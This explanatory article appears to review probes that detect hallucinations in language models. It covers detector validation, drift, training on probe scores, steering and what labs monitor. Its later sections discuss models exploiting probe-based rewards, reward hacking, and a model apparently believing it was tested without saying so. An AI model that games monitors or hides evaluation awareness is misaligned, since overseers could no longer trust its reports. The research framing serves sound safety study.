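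The team used the same prompts and tools to label the training data and to judge the final results, so consistent mistakes by Gemini could go unnoticed. They checked samples by hand to reduce this risk, but an evaluation with independent sources would be stronger evidence.

Anyone running a detector should also check some of the answers it didn't flag. Checking only flagged answers shows how many alarms are false, but not how many errors the detector misses. In the example about famous subjects, staff who checked only the alarms would find that 85% were correct and might conclude that the detector worked well, without learning that 29% of the unflagged answers were wrong.

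A fairly small random sample can reveal a problem of this size. Checking 100 unflagged answers would give an estimate of 29% with a margin of error of about 9 percentage points, and checking 1,000 would reduce the margin to about 3. Han and colleagues estimate that a web check costs less than a cent, so this need not be expensive, at least for claims that are easy to look up. The margins account for sampling error but not for mistakes by the checker.

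### Whether the justification is circular

A reader can use a validated probe to decide whether to believe a model without having to trust the model. The reason to trust the probe is its record on claims that someone checked independently, so relying on it isn't circular, even though it reads the internal states of a model that may be unreliable. Similarly, a person's blush can be good evidence that they are lying even if nothing they say is trustworthy, provided that observers have established the connection in other cases.

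A harder problem arises when nobody can check the claim. The sociologist Harry Collins described a similar problem in physics, the experimenters' regress. Physicists would test a new detector by checking whether it gives the right result. But if the phenomenon is new, they need a working detector to learn what the right result is.

One of Collins's examples was the physicist Joseph Weber's search for gravitational waves. Researchers could calibrate a detector with artificial pulses, but these only stood in for real waves. Weber suggested that the real pulses were longer than expected, and that his method of analysis was better at finding them. If he was right, a detector's success with artificial pulses would be a poor guide to its success with real ones.

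In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Experiment in Physics*, the physicist and historian Allan Franklin replies to Collins that the gravitational-wave case was atypical. He argues that the surrogate signal is clearly adequate in most experiments, and that physicists work hard to show that it is when there is doubt. Collins also described a scientist who had trouble building a new type of laser, but conceded that the circle was "readily broken" in that case. A working laser could vaporize concrete, so everyone agreed on when it was working.

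Researchers test a truthfulness probe on statements labelled true or false, which stand in for the claims they cannot check. Success on these statements can support the probe's verdict on an uncheckable claim if the claim resembles them in the ways that affect the probe. These include the model, the type of claim, its wording and, above all, how an error would arise. Success at detecting invented details about obscure people, for example, gives little reason to trust the probe on a popular misconception.

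How easily someone can establish this likeness depends on why the claim is unchecked. Sometimes any claim could be checked, but checking all of them would be too much work. An operator can then check a random sample. Because chance alone decides which claims are in the sample, the rest should be similar on average, so the circularity objection is weak in this case.

Researchers can't measure a probe's accuracy on questions that nobody can answer yet, so they have to argue that these questions are similar enough to the ones it was tested on. For an unsolved scientific question, unlike trivia, the training text contains conjectures instead of an established answer. If most experts favour a mistaken conjecture, a model might recall it just as it recalls a fact. Researchers could partly test for this with questions that were open when the model was trained but have since been settled. Good results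 would support using the probe on questions that are still open, though the questions scientists settle first may be easier than the rest.

### When the model or its users change

A detector's calibration can become outdated, which engineers call drift, even if nobody changes the model. If users in the example switched from famous subjects to obscure ones, the error rate among unflagged answers would rise from 29% to 81% with the same flag rates.

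Replacing the model is a bigger change and generally requires a new probe. A model trained from scratch starts with different random weights, so there is no reason to expect the hundredth number in its hidden state to mean the same as the hundredth number in the old model's. The two hidden states may also differ in length. Training the new probe requires recording the new model's hidden states, but developers can reuse labelled statements if the model only has to read them.

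A probe may still work after its model is fine-tuned, or trained further, because fine-tuning starts from the same weights. Prasad and colleagues found some evidence for this. They trained a set of probes on the original Gemma model to grade its corrections. After fine-tuning the model, they used the same probes to choose the best of 32 attempted corrections, reading the hidden states of either the original model or the fine-tuned one. The success rates were essentially the same. However, they tested only one training run, and it changed the model only moderately, since scores on most standard benchmarks barely moved.

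Other kinds of fine-tuning can harm a probe's performance more. In the UK AI Security Institute's tests, a probe that detected lies well in models prompted to keep a secret did much worse on models trained to keep one. An operator can't predict from either result how a particular update will affect a probe, so the safest course is to recalibrate after each update.

### Training on a probe's scores

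Developers may want to use a probe to improve a model as well as monitor it, by rewarding answers that the probe scores as accurate. But training reinforces any change that raises the score, including changes that don't make the answers more accurate. If such changes accumulate, the score becomes a less reliable sign of accuracy, and developers may not notice because the scores look good.

Prasad and colleagues tested a cautious version of this idea. When their monitor flagged a claim, Gemma had to maintain, retract or correct it. Other probes graded the retractions and corrections, and reinforcement learning rewarded the ones with high grades. To make the grades harder to exploit, they ran these probes on a frozen copy of the original model. The model in training could therefore affect its reward only through the text it wrote, not by changing how it represented that text. A separate part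 of the reward required the text to be clear and relevant.

With this system, the model produced 58% fewer hallucinations than the original. Most of the reduction came from the monitoring and corrections during use:

- **10 percentage points** came from the trained model making fewer errors before any correction.
- **35 points** came from putting the corrections into the answer, after which the model made fewer errors in the text that followed.
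- **13 points** came from repairing the flagged claims themselves.

The original model, with the same monitoring but no training, achieved a reduction of roughly 30%, so training accounted for only part of the benefit. The trained model also didn't achieve its reduction simply by saying less. Without the corrections, it made about 63 checkable claims per answer, the same as before training. With corrections in the text, the number fell by about 7%, which may account for a small part of the reduction.

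The researchers conclude that, in their experiment, learning the intended behaviour was easier for the model than evading the probes. They trained it for only 360 steps and accept that more optimization might change this. A developer who uses probe scores as rewards therefore needs checks that were not used in the training, such as a fresh comparison with outside sources.

### Why detection does not supply a correction

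Roy and colleagues tested whether a model's wrong answers could be corrected by steering its hidden states along a direction that a probe had found to separate true answers from false ones. They used seven models with 117 million to 7 billion parameters. Just before each model began its answer, they added the direction to the hidden state at one layer. They tried three strengths each way, towards "true" and towards "false", and counted how many wrong answers became right.

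None did, in any of the 42 combinations of model and steering strength. The result was also zero when Roy and colleagues steered at the final layer or let the models sample their answers at random. They suggest that the direction may accompany errors without causing them, or that changing one layer at one position may be too crude.

Another, simpler reason to expect poor results is that the researchers added the same direction for every question. That direction can't supply both the information a model needs to replace "Sydney" with "Canberra" and the different information it needs to replace "Chicago" with "Honolulu". At most, it could help the model use an answer that it already represents.

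The complete lack of successes is still surprising, because random sampling alone sometimes turns a wrong answer into a right one. The steering may have disrupted the models' answers, or the scoring may have been too strict. The study is good evidence against relying on this method, but weaker evidence about steering in general.

Steering has worked better where a model clearly had the right answer available. Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, studied 129 two-option questions that Claude 3.5 Haiku answered perfectly when asked plainly. Adding text that suggested the user had harmful intentions reduced its accuracy to 48.1%, and adjusting a single internal feature restored it to 93%. The researchers describe the results as preliminary. The adjusted feature suppressed known answers, so the result doesn't suggest that steering could supply a fact the model lacks.

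Asking a model to reconsider a flagged claim is another way to seek a correction. In Prasad and colleagues' system, the trained model correctly replaced 22% of the errors that the monitor caught, properly retracted another 36%, and mishandled the rest. Since the monitor caught only 56% of errors, the system resolved about a third of all errors.

### What laboratories monitor

Laboratories already use internal signals to study and monitor their models, but mostly to find misconduct rather than factual errors. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes Anthropic's shift from trying to explain neural networks completely towards safety work that could be useful within 6 to 18 months. One reason for the shift is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so monitors that read only a model's text may miss more. This makes monitors that read hidden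 states more important.

Some of the monitors that Anthropic runs on models in use now rely on tools that translate hidden states into words. Jack Lindsey cautions that these tools are not yet reliable enough to be the main line of defence. Lindsey's team looks for things such as deception, manipulation and awareness of being evaluated, according to *Jack Lindsey*, a profile from the research training programme MATS.

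*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes one such translation tool. One language model turns a hidden state into a written description, and another tries to reconstruct the hidden state from that description. Training rewards accurate reconstruction, which encourages the description to contain useful information but doesn't directly require it to be true or understandable. Before releasing Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic used the tool to find cases where the model appeared to believe it was being tested but didn't say so. The team then looked for support from independent methods, which is sensible because the tool has no reference standard of its own.

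Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports probes that detect reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score by exploiting the way its work is graded. These probes can run in real time at large scale. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) includes mistakes, which include factual errors, among the things a monitor should catch, and says that an alarm can trigger automatic safeguards or human review. It also warns that researchers poorly understand the limits of many monitoring techniques.

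A monitor for deception or reward hacking gives users little reason to trust a model's factual claims. If no detector of false claims is running, true and false answers are equally likely to appear without a warning. The likelihood ratio is then 1, so the absence of a warning is no evidence that an answer is true.

### What to do after an alarm

The simplest response to an alarm is to abstain, either by withholding the answer or by saying that it is uncertain. Abstaining requires no other source, but it leaves the question unanswered. At the illustrative flag rates, withholding every flagged answer about famous subjects would remove 29.3 wrong answers and 5.2 right ones.

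Real refusals may be less selective. Cheang and colleagues trained LLaMA to decline questions that led to unassociated errors, then measured how often it refused. At those rates, the model would decline 47 of the 100 questions about famous subjects, including 15 it would have answered correctly. About 31% of its remaining answers would still be wrong.

Looking the fact up can replace a wrong answer with the right one, instead of only removing it. Suppose a search gives the right answer 90% of the time. Checking only the 34.5 flagged answers would raise the number of right answers from 52 to about 78. Checking the same number at random would raise it to only 65, so the alarms would double the benefit of each search. Checking all 100 would give 90 right answers but take almost three times as many searches.

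Roy and colleagues suggest starting the search before the model writes anything, using a probe at the end of the question. This would avoid showing the reader an answer that the system later withdraws. Their probes were weak at that position, so many searches would be unnecessary and many errors would not trigger one. Prasad and colleagues propose using a probe that takes little compute for the clear cases and passing uncertain ones to a checker that takes more. That would help with guesses but not with associated errors, which can look like clear cases of knowledge.

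Asking a person makes sense when the stakes are high, when sources conflict or when the answer isn't written down anywhere. But it is the slowest and most expensive option, so it matters a great deal how often the model's answers are false. In the example where 5% of answers were false, only 24% of alarms were correct. A reviewer would then examine about three sound answers for every faulty one and might start to dismiss the alarms. The reviewer also needs evidence beyond their own memory, because the same popular misconception may affect both their judgment and the model's answer.

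These responses all begin with an alarm, so they don't help with errors that the detector misses. In the example, even perfect searches on every flagged answer would leave 18.7 wrong answers out of 100, most of them associated errors. But facts about famous people are usually well documented and easy to look up, so an important claim about a well-known subject is worth checking whether or not there is an alarm.
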